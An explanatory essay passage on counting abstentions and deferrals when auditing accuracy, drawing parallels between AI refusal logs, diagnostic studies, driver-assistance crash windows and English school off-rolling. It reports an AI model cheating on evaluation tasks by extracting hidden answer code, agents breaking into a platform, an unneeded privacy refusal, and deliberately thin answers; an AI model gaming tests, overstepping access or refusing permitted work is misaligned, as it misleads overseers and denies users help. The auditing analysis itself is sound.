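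Diagnostic studies usually put their results in a two-by-two table, with rows for positive and negative tests and columns for people with and without the disease. This table has no place for patients without a test result, so in 2012 Schuetz and colleagues used a three-by-two table, which adds a row for them. The table below applies the IDx-DR rates to 1,000 imaginary patients. It assumes that the published sensitivity and specificity cover only patients with usable images, and that the disease was equally common among patients without them.

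| Test result | Disease | No disease |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive | 200 | 68 |
| No result | 9 | 30 |
| Negative | 29 | 664 |

The 39 patients without a result change the rates in different ways, depending on what happens to them.

| Treatment of the 39 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| The study leaves them out | 87% | 91% |
| The clinic refers them all to a specialist | 88% | 87% |
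| The clinic sends them all home | 84% | 91% |
| The study counts them all as errors | 84% | 87% |

The last row follows a rule called "intention to diagnose". As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, it counts a patient without a result as a missed case if the patient has the disease, and as a false alarm if not. This prevents a study from overstating accuracy. In the trial, the system had to exceed 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity. On these assumptions, it would have narrowly missed the sensitivity target under the stricter rule. But the rule assumes a worse outcome than any real clinic could produce, since no clinic can send home every sick patient without a usable image while referring every healthy one. If all these patients see a specialist, the second row is the fairest description.

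Schuetz and colleagues developed their argument from 26 studies of coronary CT angiography, a scan of the arteries that supply the heart. A re-analysis, *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, found that intention to diagnose gave lower estimates of accuracy than leaving out the unreadable scans. But a statistical model that treated those scans as missing data gave estimates close to those from leaving them out. Intention to diagnose may therefore exaggerate the effect of leaving scans out, provided the unreadable scans would otherwise have been about as easy to interpret as the rest. That is doubtful here, because calcium deposits in the arteries often make the scans unreadable.

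Counting unreadable scans does not necessarily change which test comes out best. In *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing*, a conservative rule for scans without a clear result lowered the CT scan's sensitivity and specificity, but it still outperformed an exercise test and a nuclear scan. Studies with older scanners covered 47.8 per cent of the patients and produced most of the unclear results.

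### Crashes after a handover

Driver-assistance software defers to a person when it hands back control of the car. If the car crashes a few seconds later, whoever calculates the crash rate has to assign the crash to either the software or the driver.

In the United States, companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) if driving software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For software that needs a supervising driver, the rule covers crashes in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user. NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), confirms that the agency is keeping the 30-second window. The window allows for the time a handover takes and for "mode confusion", when a driver is unsure whether the car is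 driving itself. The agency plans to turn its current order into permanent regulations and will keep considering the window's length as it does so.

Tesla counts a crash in the crash rate for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its most advanced assistance software, if the software was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety evidence for European regulators, says that this allows for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take over. The window also covers crashes where the software switches itself off just before impact. NHTSA uses a longer window of 30 seconds, so if a driver takes over ten seconds before a serious crash, Tesla must report the crash to NHTSA but does not count it in the software's crash rate. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 130 metres in five seconds and 800 metres in 30. The five-second limit leaves out crashes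 that follow an earlier takeover, much as the January census date leaves out pupils who were taken off a school's roll before it.

Tesla's figures give a rough idea of how much the window could matter. On North American highways between January and October 2025, cars using the software had 142 major collisions in 1,206 million miles, or 0.118 per million. Teslas under manual control, but with safety features such as automatic emergency braking, had 2,430 in 11,409 million miles, or 0.213 per million. The rates would be equal if about 104 of the manual collisions had happened between 5 and 30 seconds after the software went off and were counted against the software instead. Moving them would cut the manual total by 4 per cent and increase the software's total by 73 per cent. The window therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, though it could explain some of it.

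In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, criticises an earlier Tesla report that used the same five-second window. He argues that drivers can take much longer than that to react to an unexpected danger, so a longer window would probably reveal more crashes to which the software contributed. NHTSA's reports can't resolve this, because the agency does not collect the total mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. It describes its reporting system as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare technologies.

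A longer window is not always more accurate. If a driver has been in control for 25 seconds and then runs a red light and crashes, the software may have had nothing to do with it. NHTSA can collect such cases because it investigates further before concluding that a vehicle has a defect. A crash rate is calculated without that investigation, so any cut-off will put some crashes in the wrong category.

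Where drivers choose to use the software also affects the comparison. Koopman suggests that they use it on easier miles, and cites reports that it switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers. Tesla compares crash rates separately for four types of road, which removes some of this effect. But the company acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, all of which could influence when drivers turn the software on.

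The driver who takes over may not be ready to drive. Before August 2023, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes that allegedly involved Autopilot, an older Tesla system. It found a trend of avoidable crashes in which an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In the whole-system formula, e is the error rate of someone who may have stopped watching the road, often in a situation that was already going wrong, so the driver's record in ordinary driving would be a poor estimate of it.

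### Credit for the final result

Tesla's crash rates measure the software and the driver together. The company lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for its low collision rates. If a driver takes over and avoids a lorry, the miles driven up to that point improve the software's rate. If the driver hits the lorry ten seconds after taking over, the collision counts as manual driving. Apart from leaving out these later collisions, the rate is a reasonable measure of supervised driving, but it does not measure how safe the car would be without a supervisor.

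Some language models defer questions to another model. Claude Fable 5 passed 9 per cent of the Omniscience questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 also gave 9 per cent of the answers counted in Fable 5's accuracy score of 65.4 per cent, Fable 5 itself answered between 56.4 and 65.4 per cent of all the questions correctly, depending on how many Opus 4.8 got right.

The combined figure suits a customer whose service uses the same fallback, because that customer receives both models' answers, but it doesn't measure Fable 5's own accuracy. In one set of its scores, Vals AI counted every deferred question as a failure. This removes the older model's contribution but may underestimate Fable 5, which might have answered some of those questions correctly. Measuring Fable 5's accuracy on all inputs would require its shadow answers, the ones it would have given to the deferred questions.

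A safety test that ignores the fallback model can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a strong model receives 100 harmful requests and passes all of them to a weaker model, which answers 30. The strong model's harmful-response rate is zero, but users have received 30 harmful answers. Those answers may be less dangerous because the weaker model knows less, which would be a good reason to pass requests to it. To find out, a tester has to grade the weaker model's answers.

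### Unequal effects on different groups

Abstention can affect some groups of people much more than others, just as some groups of pupils are more likely to leave English schools. Suppose the 200 hard inputs in the example all come from speakers of one dialect. When the system answered everything, it gave them 120 wrong answers. With the abstention rule, it answers 50 of their questions and gets 30 wrong, and the person who takes the other 150 gets 90 wrong. The developer can report a rise in accuracy, but the dialect speakers still receive 120 wrong answers, and most of them now have to wait for a person to reply.

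*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of abstention on five datasets in which models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. One dataset consists of chest X-rays, some showing fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube. Those patients are the most important to detect, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated.

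The researchers gradually raised the confidence that a model needed before it would answer. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little or nothing. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100 to 50 per cent raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent and the next-worst group's from 77 to 95 per cent, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. When the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others.

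Abstention can lower accuracy on a group when the model is confidently wrong about that group. Jones and colleagues gave each answer a margin, which is the model's confidence, made positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstention removes the answers with margins closest to zero, roughly half of which are right. Accuracy on the remaining answers therefore rises if most of the model's answers about the group were right, and falls if most were wrong, as they were for the worst group in the celebrity photographs. Jones and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the distribution of margins is symmetric and meets a condition on its shape, as a bell curve does.

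Confident errors are a particular problem for deferral. If the model is wrongly confident that an X-ray shows no fluid, it does not pass the image to a doctor, so the patient gets neither a correct answer nor a second opinion. Sending more uncertain cases to doctors would not help that patient.

Jones and colleagues tested whether the wider gaps came only from answering fewer questions. For each threshold, they built a comparison with the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real system, but drawn at random, without regard to group, from all the answers the model would have given. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst group than this comparison, so the confidence scores themselves favoured groups on which the model already did well.

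The researchers also tested group distributionally robust optimisation as a remedy. This method minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss. Models trained this way had similar accuracy for every group before any abstention. As they abstained more, the worst group's accuracy rose at about the same rate as in the random comparison, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires training data labelled by group, which developers do not always have.

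Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases a model answered, and left the consequences of abstention and differences in coverage between groups to later research. Outcomes can differ greatly between groups even when selective accuracy is equal. Suppose a system is right on 95 per cent of its answers for each of two groups, but answers 90 per cent of cases from one and 40 per cent from the other. If a person decides the remaining cases and gets 20 per cent of them wrong, the overall error rate is 6.5 per cent for the first group and 14 per cent for the second.

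## Collecting the records an audit needs

An auditor can follow a case after it leaves only if somebody has recorded where it went, and English school records often do not show this. When Ofsted compared the censuses of January 2017 and January 2018, it found over 20,000 pupil movements between Years 10 and 11, and did not know where about half of the pupils had gone. England has since begun to close some of these gaps, and both the changes and the remaining gaps suggest what an AI log should contain.

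### Gaps in the school records

Until this autumn, schools had to tell the government why a pupil had left only if they had permanently excluded the pupil. Nobody collected national figures on managed moves, and local records were patchy. Devon County Council's *Mainstream Schools Managed Moves*, a reply to an information request, does not give the number of unsuccessful moves that ended with the pupil back at the old school, because schools no longer had to report them. Schools Week's *Managed moves* reports that the Education Policy Institute has urged councils to monitor what happens to these pupils and to involve an independent representative of the child's interests.

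In its February white paper on schools, *Every Child Achieving and Thriving* (2026), the Department for Education acknowledged a "lack of visibility". Officials will build a dashboard of pupil movements at each school and question the trust or council responsible if the pattern suggests off-rolling. They will look hardest at schools where trends in special needs, free school meals or demography differ from those in the local area. The department will also review each year why children leave their schools, and try to give Ofsted more timely data. If inspectors find bad practice, they will probably grade the school's leadership as needing "urgent improvement", which normally leads to government intervention.

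The dashboard and annual review are internal, so parents will not see them. The white paper also includes plans for public School Profiles showing each school's attainment, progress and attendance. The listed contents do not include departures, though the department may add more.

Jon Andrews, the Education Policy Institute's interim chief executive, welcomed the plan but pointed out that a dashboard can only pick out unusual patterns and cannot show whether a particular move was good for the child. In Schools Week's *Off-rolling curbs welcomed, but warnings over ‘gaps in data’*, he called for a record of every move, including those into home education, and the reason for it. Carlie Goldsmith of Impetus, an education charity, warned in the same article that national oversight can make it harder to spot bad practice locally.

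The Department for Education now collects part of what Andrews wanted. Under *Data items 2026 to 2027*, its guidance for this year's censuses, schools must report the start date and destination of every managed move and choose one of three reasons for it. The autumn census covered moves that began in August and September. The spring census will cover those that begin between 1 October and 20 January, so a national count of managed moves in the months before the Year 11 count date won't be available until early 2027.

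None of the three reasons shows who suggested the move or whether the parents felt free to refuse. One is also ambiguous. The department describes it as a transfer "following a period of exclusion", but Arbor's *How to record a managed move*, a guide to software that schools use for their registers, describes an exclusion that the school cancelled before the governors met. Two school offices could therefore record the same move differently. The cancelled exclusions would particularly interest an investigator, because a family might have agreed to the move to get the exclusion cancelled.

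The new data cover only permanent transfers, so a failed trial would not appear as a managed move. Schools still do not have to give a reason when a parent withdraws a child to teach at home. There may also be fewer managed moves to count, because new guidance says that oversubscribed schools should not put pupils on managed moves ahead of their waiting lists. Lucas (2026) reported in June, in *Managed moves could be ‘consigned to the history books’*, that this could almost end the practice. A low first national figure could mean that more pupils are staying at their schools, or that they are leaving in ways that need no explanation.

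### What to record about each input

England's January list of Year 11 pupils omits those who left in the autumn. The Education Policy Institute avoided this problem by starting with everyone in a year group and tracing them forwards. An AI developer can do the same by saving the complete list of test questions before running the test. The developer should publish the number of questions and a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone adds, removes or edits a question.

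A live service can't list its inputs in advance, but it can number them consecutively as they arrive, before any filter or model receives them. A gap in the numbers will then reveal a deleted entry.

Schools already use a check that would also work well for AI logs. In the spring census, software adds up the pupils who, at a set time, are due in class, in private study, not due in because they are part-time, or at another school or provider. If the total does not match the roll, the school gets an error message. For an AI system, the answered inputs and the exits at each stage should add up to the number of inputs that arrived, and any shortfall is the number of unrecorded exits.

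Each input also needs an identifier that stays the same through retries and hand-overs. When Claude Fable 5 passes a question to Claude Opus 4.8, for example, both models should log it under the same number. Otherwise the log will contain two inputs, one declined and one answered, with nothing to show that they were the same question. A retry should keep the original number and add an attempt number. If the user rewords the question, the new version can have its own number and a link to the old one.

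England has a similar problem when children move between services that keep separate records. Lucas (2026) reports in *DfE to test integrating NHS numbers into school systems* that ministers are preparing to test the use of NHS numbers, which identify patients in the health service, in school systems. The test is part of a plan to give each child a single identifier. Chantler-Hicks and Dyson explain in *Schools white paper* that the government also wants a "data spine" to connect pupil records, attendance and assessments held in different systems. Such links could make it much easier to find a child who has disappeared from a school roll, but they also make the data easier to misuse, and Lucas reports that privacy experts are worried about this.

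The log should record which component stopped the input, whether the model, a filter, a router that directs questions to different models, a time limit or a person. It should record the reason separately, because one component can stop inputs for many reasons and several components can stop them for the same reason. The model's explanation is not enough. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 cited privacy when it declined to name a wedding venue that was public knowledge. The log should instead give the rule that blocked the answer, or the confidence score and the threshold it fell below.

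A pupil may leave for more than one reason, but when schools report a placement in alternative provision, they give only the main one. If an excluded pupil also has a mental health need, the recorded reason is the exclusion. An AI log can record more than one reason for each abstention.

Refusals may rise because the developer has changed the system or because users have started asking harder questions. To tell these apart, an auditor needs to know the version of every component, including the filter and the operator's standing instructions. Changing any of these can affect how often the system abstains, even if the model stays the same.

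Logs should also preserve old entries. If a pupil's part-time timetable in alternative provision changes during a placement, the school reports only the latest one. Arbor's software lets staff remove a managed move from a pupil's record by unticking a box. Staff need a way to correct mistakes, but an audit log should record each correction as a new entry, with the date and the name of the person who made it.

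Arbor's software requires staff to enter the destination school, the start date and the reason before they can save a pupil's managed move. But staff see these fields only after they tick a box to say that the departure is a managed move. An AI log would have the same weakness if it created an entry only when the model classified its own response as a refusal, so it should create an entry for every input as soon as the input arrives.

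The outcome may take weeks to arrive, particularly in medicine. The school census allows for a similar delay with permanent exclusions, which can still be under review on census day. Schools report exclusions for the previous two terms, and the department uses only the latest information for each term to avoid counting any twice. An AI operator can likewise leave the outcome blank and fill it in later. Some outcomes will never be known, and the operator should mark them as unknown in the log rather than drop those cases.

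### A sample log

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A filter blocks questions containing certain words, and a router sends some of the others to an older model. A staff member checks some of the draft answers. The pharmacy installs a new version of the software just before 09:10.

| Input | Time | Version | Stopped by | Reason | Destination | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
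| 1 | 09:00 | 12 | – | – | User | Correct answer |
| 2 | 09:02 | 12 | Filter | Blocked word: "overdose" | Nobody | Not known |
| 3, attempt 1 | 09:05 | 12 | Time limit | No answer in 30 seconds | Attempt 2 | – |
| 3, attempt 2 | 09:06 | 12 | – | – | User | Wrong answer |
| 4 | 09:10 | 13 | Model | Confidence below threshold | Pharmacist | Correct answer |
| 5 | 09:12 | 13 | Router | Child's dose | Older model | Wrong answer |
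| 6 | 09:15 | 13 | Person | Child's dose | Pharmacist | Correct answer |
| 7 | 09:18 | 13 | – | – | User | Correct answer |

The log has eight rows for seven inputs because input 3 took two attempts. The chatbot itself answered inputs 1, 3 and 7, so its coverage is 3 out of 7, or 43 per cent.

The pharmacy could get a higher coverage figure by leaving out some of the exits. If it omits inputs 2 and 5, which never reached the main model, coverage is 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent. If it also omits input 6, because the model produced an answer before a person withheld it, coverage is 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent. This last figure counts only the model's own refusals as exits, and those are all that a search of its responses for phrases like "I can't help" would find.

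Of the four exits, one was a refusal and three were deferrals. The filter, the model, the router and the member of staff each stopped one input, so sorting by component reveals no pattern. Sorting by reason shows that two of the four were about children's doses. The pharmacy would miss this if the router had logged "child's dose" and the member of staff had typed "paediatric query", so every entry needs to use the same list of reasons.

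Version 12 answered two of its three inputs and version 13 answered one of its four. Seven inputs are far too few to judge an update, but the same comparison over several thousand could show whether abstention rose when the software changed. The draft that the member of staff withheld for input 6 is also worth keeping, because it can already serve as a shadow answer.

### Exits that a refusal count misses

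Even a careful count of refusals will leave out some exits. Most of them have a close counterpart in schools.

| What happens to the input | Why it is not a refusal | School counterpart | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes it before the test | The model never receives it | A pupil leaves before the January census | The original list, and each removal with its reason |
| An error or time-out occurs, and the tester drops it from the score | The model does not decline | The department removes a pupil from the results after the census | Every failed attempt, and how the tester scored it |
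| The system gives an evasive or deliberately thin answer | It looks like an answer | A pupil stays on the roll with a part-time timetable | A grade for how much of the question the answer covers |
| The user has stopped asking, so it never arrives | There is nothing to decline | A parent gives up on getting support and teaches the child at home | Users who do not return after an exit |

Removing an input or an attempt can be justified. The answer key may be wrong for a test question, just as a pupil may have left England before the exams. But a reader can't tell from the published score whether the tester removed ten faulty questions or ten that were hard for the model.

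Dropping attempts can change a result greatly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, but it published them all and explained why they differed. If it had published only the 71 hours, readers would not have known that some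 of the longest tasks were missing.

Thin answers are harder to count because somebody has to judge them. Schools have a simpler task when they report alternative provision. They must say whether a placement is full-time or part-time and, if part-time, how many sessions a week the pupil should attend. A similar entry for an AI answer might record that the user asked for a dose, the side effects and a list of medicines to avoid, but received only the side effects. When the parts of a question are less obvious, two graders could separately score a random sample of answers, and the operator could report how often they agreed.

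Users who stop asking can make a system look better without any change to it. The invented system from earlier sections receives 1,000 inputs and declines 150. Suppose each input comes from a different person, and 100 of the people it turns away do not come back. The next month, everyone else sends the same questions and gets the same responses. The system now answers 850 of 900 inputs, so its coverage has risen from 85 to 94.4 per cent. An operator cannot explain the rise from a log of inputs alone, because the log does not include questions that people stopped sending. The operator would need to check whether people the system refused were less likely to return than people it answered. Some of those who left will have found help elsewhere, so it would be worth asking a few of them.

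The white paper notes that more children are moving into home education or unregistered alternative provision, and that people attribute this to unmet special needs. A parent who gives up on getting support may never have discussed leaving with the school. The school has not necessarily off-rolled the child, but it no longer has to meet the child's needs.

### Who could read the logs

An operator can't simply publish a log of refused requests, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and crimes. Outsiders who want to check a developer's figures therefore need private access, and Anthropic and OpenAI began offering some this autumn.

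Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR staff would have "employee-like access". The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the company can require them to remove certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

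When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR examined thousands of company logs on laptops that the company supplied, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). The report adds that Anthropic does not pay METR and that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Critics still see a possible conflict of interest and want stronger government oversight.

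OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their training or the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*).

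Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December, with access to a handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

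Abstention is harder to audit if the developer selects which evaluations the auditor sees, because the auditor can check the denominators in those but cannot know what the others contain. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more, however, and will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. An auditor on these terms could ask for the abstention log and tell the public if the developer refused.

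Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's evaluations detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Neither Transluce nor Apollo has set out to study abstention, but access to staff and transcripts may also help answer questions about refusals if someone chooses to investigate them.

An auditor may also need the developer's permission to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

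Anthropic can redact customer data, so METR probably could not publish individual refused requests from users. Most of an abstention audit does not need them. The pharmacy's log contains nothing that a user wrote except one blocked word, yet it is enough to calculate coverage and count the reasons. An operator could publish totals from such a log, keep the questions in a separate file, and let an auditor read a random sample on site. The auditor needs to read some questions to judge whether a refusal was sensible or an answer was thin.

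A log can still identify people after the text is removed. In a small town, a time and a reason such as "child's dose" might be enough for someone at the pharmacy to recognise a customer. Publishing monthly totals and combining very small groups would reduce that risk, but would also hide what happens to people with unusual needs.

### Laws, codes and contracts

Access agreements let certain auditors see specific records, but they do not require every developer to calculate its coverage. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic describes this as a promise about access. Transluce will use AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard, to describe its working conditions, which should help readers judge how independent its work was.

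Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically. Article 15 requires the systems' instructions to state their accuracy and the metrics used. Neither article mentions coverage or abstention. Technical standards and industry rules may be more specific, so a hospital or bank judging a product should check the ones that apply to it.

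The 30-second window in American crash reporting shows that a regulator can demand information about what happens after a hand-over. A similar rule for a medical system might require its maker to report serious errors in cases the system had passed to a doctor.

A buyer can also ask for these records in the contract. The pharmacy, for instance, could require its supplier to log every input on arrival, to report each software version's coverage and reasons for refusals, and to let an independent auditor read a sample of the refused questions. It would be best to agree these terms before installation, since nobody can log inputs after a filter has discarded them.

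## Estimating the score with the missing cases included

Once an auditor can identify the missing cases from a log, they can estimate what the score would have been with those cases included. FFT Education Datalab tried this for English schools in June 2025, after the Who's Losing Learning Coalition had asked in a report for every move off a school's roll to be "equally visible and accountable". The researchers followed the pupils who were in Year 7 in January 2020 and reached the end of Year 11 in 2024. They described three possible changes to the league tables, each of which has an equivalent for AI. Unlike schools, AI developers can also often make the system produce the missing answers.

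### Three remedies for school league tables

The simplest remedy is to leave the scores as they are and publish the number of pupils who joined and left each school alongside them. Nationally, the year group had 609,000 pupils in Year 7, and the 2024 tables included 587,000. About 30,000 joined after January of Year 7, and 46,000 left. Datalab could find no destination for 24,000 of those who left. Another 44,000 moved between mainstream schools.

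At 24 schools, the Year 11 group was more than 25 per cent smaller at the end than the group that had started Year 7. Some of these schools are close to studio schools or university technical colleges that recruit at 14, so Datalab would also publish where the pupils went. A parent who sees that a quarter of the pupils have gone can ask the school about it. But publishing these figures does not change the score, so a school still gains from losing weak pupils if most people look only at the score.

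Another remedy is to score everyone who started Year 7 at a school, wherever they finished. FFT Education Datalab recalculated Progress 8 on this basis for 3,134 schools. At more than 2,100, the score changed by no more than 0.1, equivalent to each pupil gaining or losing one grade in one subject. Scores fell by at least 0.5 at ten schools and rose by at least 0.5 at 22. A school's score can rise because the calculation leaves out pupils who joined late and did badly, or because it includes leavers who did well elsewhere.

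A school could not raise this score by removing a pupil unless the pupil then did better somewhere else. But a pupil who arrived in Year 9 would not count towards it, so the school would have little reason to admit that pupil or help them catch up. The school might also become more selective about its Year 7 intake. Datalab would publish the new score alongside the existing one, which counts late arrivals. However, the existing score would still reward schools for removing pupils before January.

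The last remedy weights each pupil by the time spent on the school's roll. There are 14 terms from the autumn of Year 7 to the spring of Year 11, so a pupil who leaves after the autumn term of Year 9 has spent seven of them there and counts as half a pupil. The weighting changed the scores of 2,420 schools (77 per cent) by no more than 0.1 and lowered those of 6 schools by at least 0.5. Datalab points out that a large fall could mean that many pupils left early and later did badly, or that many joined late and made good progress.

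Weighting reduces the incentive to remove a pupil, but by less if the pupil leaves earlier in the course. Suppose a pupil with average results at age 11 is heading for no GCSE results, in a year group of 180 whose other pupils have an average score of zero. Under the current rule, removing the pupil at Christmas in Year 11 raises the school's score by about 0.023. With weighting, the gain is only about 0.002, because the pupil has spent 13 of the 14 terms there. Removing the pupil halfway through the 14 terms would raise the score by about 0.011. Datalab acknowledges that some schools might still try to lose pupils to reduce those pupils' weight in the score.

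### Pupils with no known result

Both recalculations need a result for every pupil, including the 24,000 with no known destination. Datalab gave a score of zero to these pupils and to about 2,000 others who were still on a school's roll but not in the 2024 tables. Zero is accurate for a pupil who left school and never took an exam, but far too low for one who moved to Canada and is doing well there.

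The assumption can greatly affect an individual school's score. In the earlier example, counting ten middle-band pupils with no results as zeros lowered the score of a year group of 180 by about 0.23, more than most schools' scores changed in the whole exercise. If all ten had emigrated, the fall would have come entirely from the zeros.

In an earlier version of this work, in 2018, FFT Education Datalab recalculated the 2017 scores of 62 multi-academy trusts (organisations that run several academies), weighting pupils by their terms on roll. It published two sets of scores. One gave zero to pupils with no recorded exams, and the other left them out, along with pupils whose results had not counted towards any school. Datalab estimated that 50 to 60 per cent of the pupils it left out were no longer in the population, for instance because they had emigrated, and thought that the true effect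 of weighting probably lay between the two sets.

With the zeros included, 44 trusts scored lower, 15 scored higher and 3 were unchanged. The average change was −0.04, and changes ranged from −0.23 to +0.22.

| Trust | Published Progress 8 | Weighted, missing results scored zero | Weighted, pupils without counted results left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harris Federation | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Outwood Grange | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
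| Delta | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ark Schools | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Northern Schools Trust | −0.30 | −0.53 | −0.42 |
| Hart Schools Trust | −1.21 | −0.99 | −0.96 |

The zeros account for about half of the fall at Ark and at Northern Schools Trust, very little of it at Outwood Grange, and none of it at Delta. The scores at Outwood Grange and Delta fell almost entirely because of pupils with known results, whether leavers who did badly elsewhere or late arrivals who did well.

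Several trusts replied to the figures in Schools Week. According to Robertson, in *Major MAT Progress 8 scores tumble when accounting for ex-pupils*, Harris said that London's pupils move unusually often and that it was the only large trust based entirely in the capital. Datalab had also found the biggest effects in inner London, so this probably explains part of the fall. (The article gives Ark's scores as 0.22 and 0.11, but in Datalab's table those belong to another trust, United Learning.)

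Outwood Grange said that its league table position had barely changed and that it was "nonsense" to suggest it had made pupils leave. Its position did change little, from sixth to seventh, because other high-scoring trusts also fell. Harris, for example, went from third to sixth. Northern Schools Trust said it had excluded eight Year 11 pupils under a zero-tolerance policy on drugs. The Seckford Foundation, which fell from 0.45 to 0.33, said that parents had moved six pupils and that its small year group magnified the effect. Delta did not respond.

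These replies are about why pupils left. A recalculated score cannot show that, and Datalab said its figures were not evidence of off-rolling. Philip Nye, the lead researcher, told Schools Week that weighting would reduce the incentive to off-roll but not remove it.

### The same remedies for AI

For an AI system, the equivalent of publishing joiners and leavers is publishing coverage and destinations. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends reporting abstention rates next to accuracy, broken down by type of problem, because two models with 85 per cent accuracy are behaving differently if one abstains on 5 per cent of problems and the other on 40 per cent. For the invented system with 1,000 inputs, the breakdown would show that all 150 abstentions were on hard inputs. Data on destinations would show how many of the 150 went to a person, and how many of those the person got right.

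Scoring every input the system admitted is equivalent to scoring every pupil who started Year 7. The invented system scores 78 per cent if each abstention counts as a failure, as Datalab did with missing pupils, and 84 per cent if its shadow answers are used instead. An operator could still raise either figure by controlling which inputs the system admits, much as a school might through its Year 7 admissions. If a filter discards difficult questions before they are numbered in the log, they don't count as admitted inputs, and both figures leave them out.

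Weighting by terms works less well for AI systems. A school that taught a pupil for seven of 14 terms probably did about half of the teaching, so sharing the result in that proportion is reasonable. When a chatbot passes a question to a pharmacist after two seconds, the time each spent on it doesn't show who deserves credit for the answer. The chatbot contributed nothing to the pharmacist's answer, but it was right to defer if its own answer would have been wrong. NHTSA's 30-second rule for crash reports holds driving software to account after a handover, but it counts the whole crash and doesn't divide responsibility between the software and the driver.

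It makes more sense to compare the result with deferral to what the system would have done alone. For systems that defer to an expert, *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) suggests taking the expert's score on the deferred cases and subtracting the score the system would have got on them. If a person gets 120 of the 150 deferred inputs right and the system would have got 60, deferral has gained 60 correct answers, or 6 percentage points over all 1,000 inputs.

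A chain of models shows why this comparison is useful. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained five versions of a small model on difficult maths problems, each with a different penalty for wrong answers. They gave every problem to the most cautious version first and passed it down the chain until one version answered. The chain got 90.0 per cent of the problems right, only 1.5 points more than the version with no penalty, which almost never abstained and got 88.5 per cent right by itself. Comparing the chain only with the most cautious version, which got 62.9 per cent right alone, would suggest that handing problems over had gained 27 points.

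### Worst-case and best-case bounds

The invented system answered 850 of its 1,000 inputs and got 780 right. From these figures alone, a reader can work out that its accuracy on all 1,000 inputs would be between 78 per cent (780 right), if all 150 withheld answers would have been wrong, and 93 per cent (930 right), if they would all have been right.

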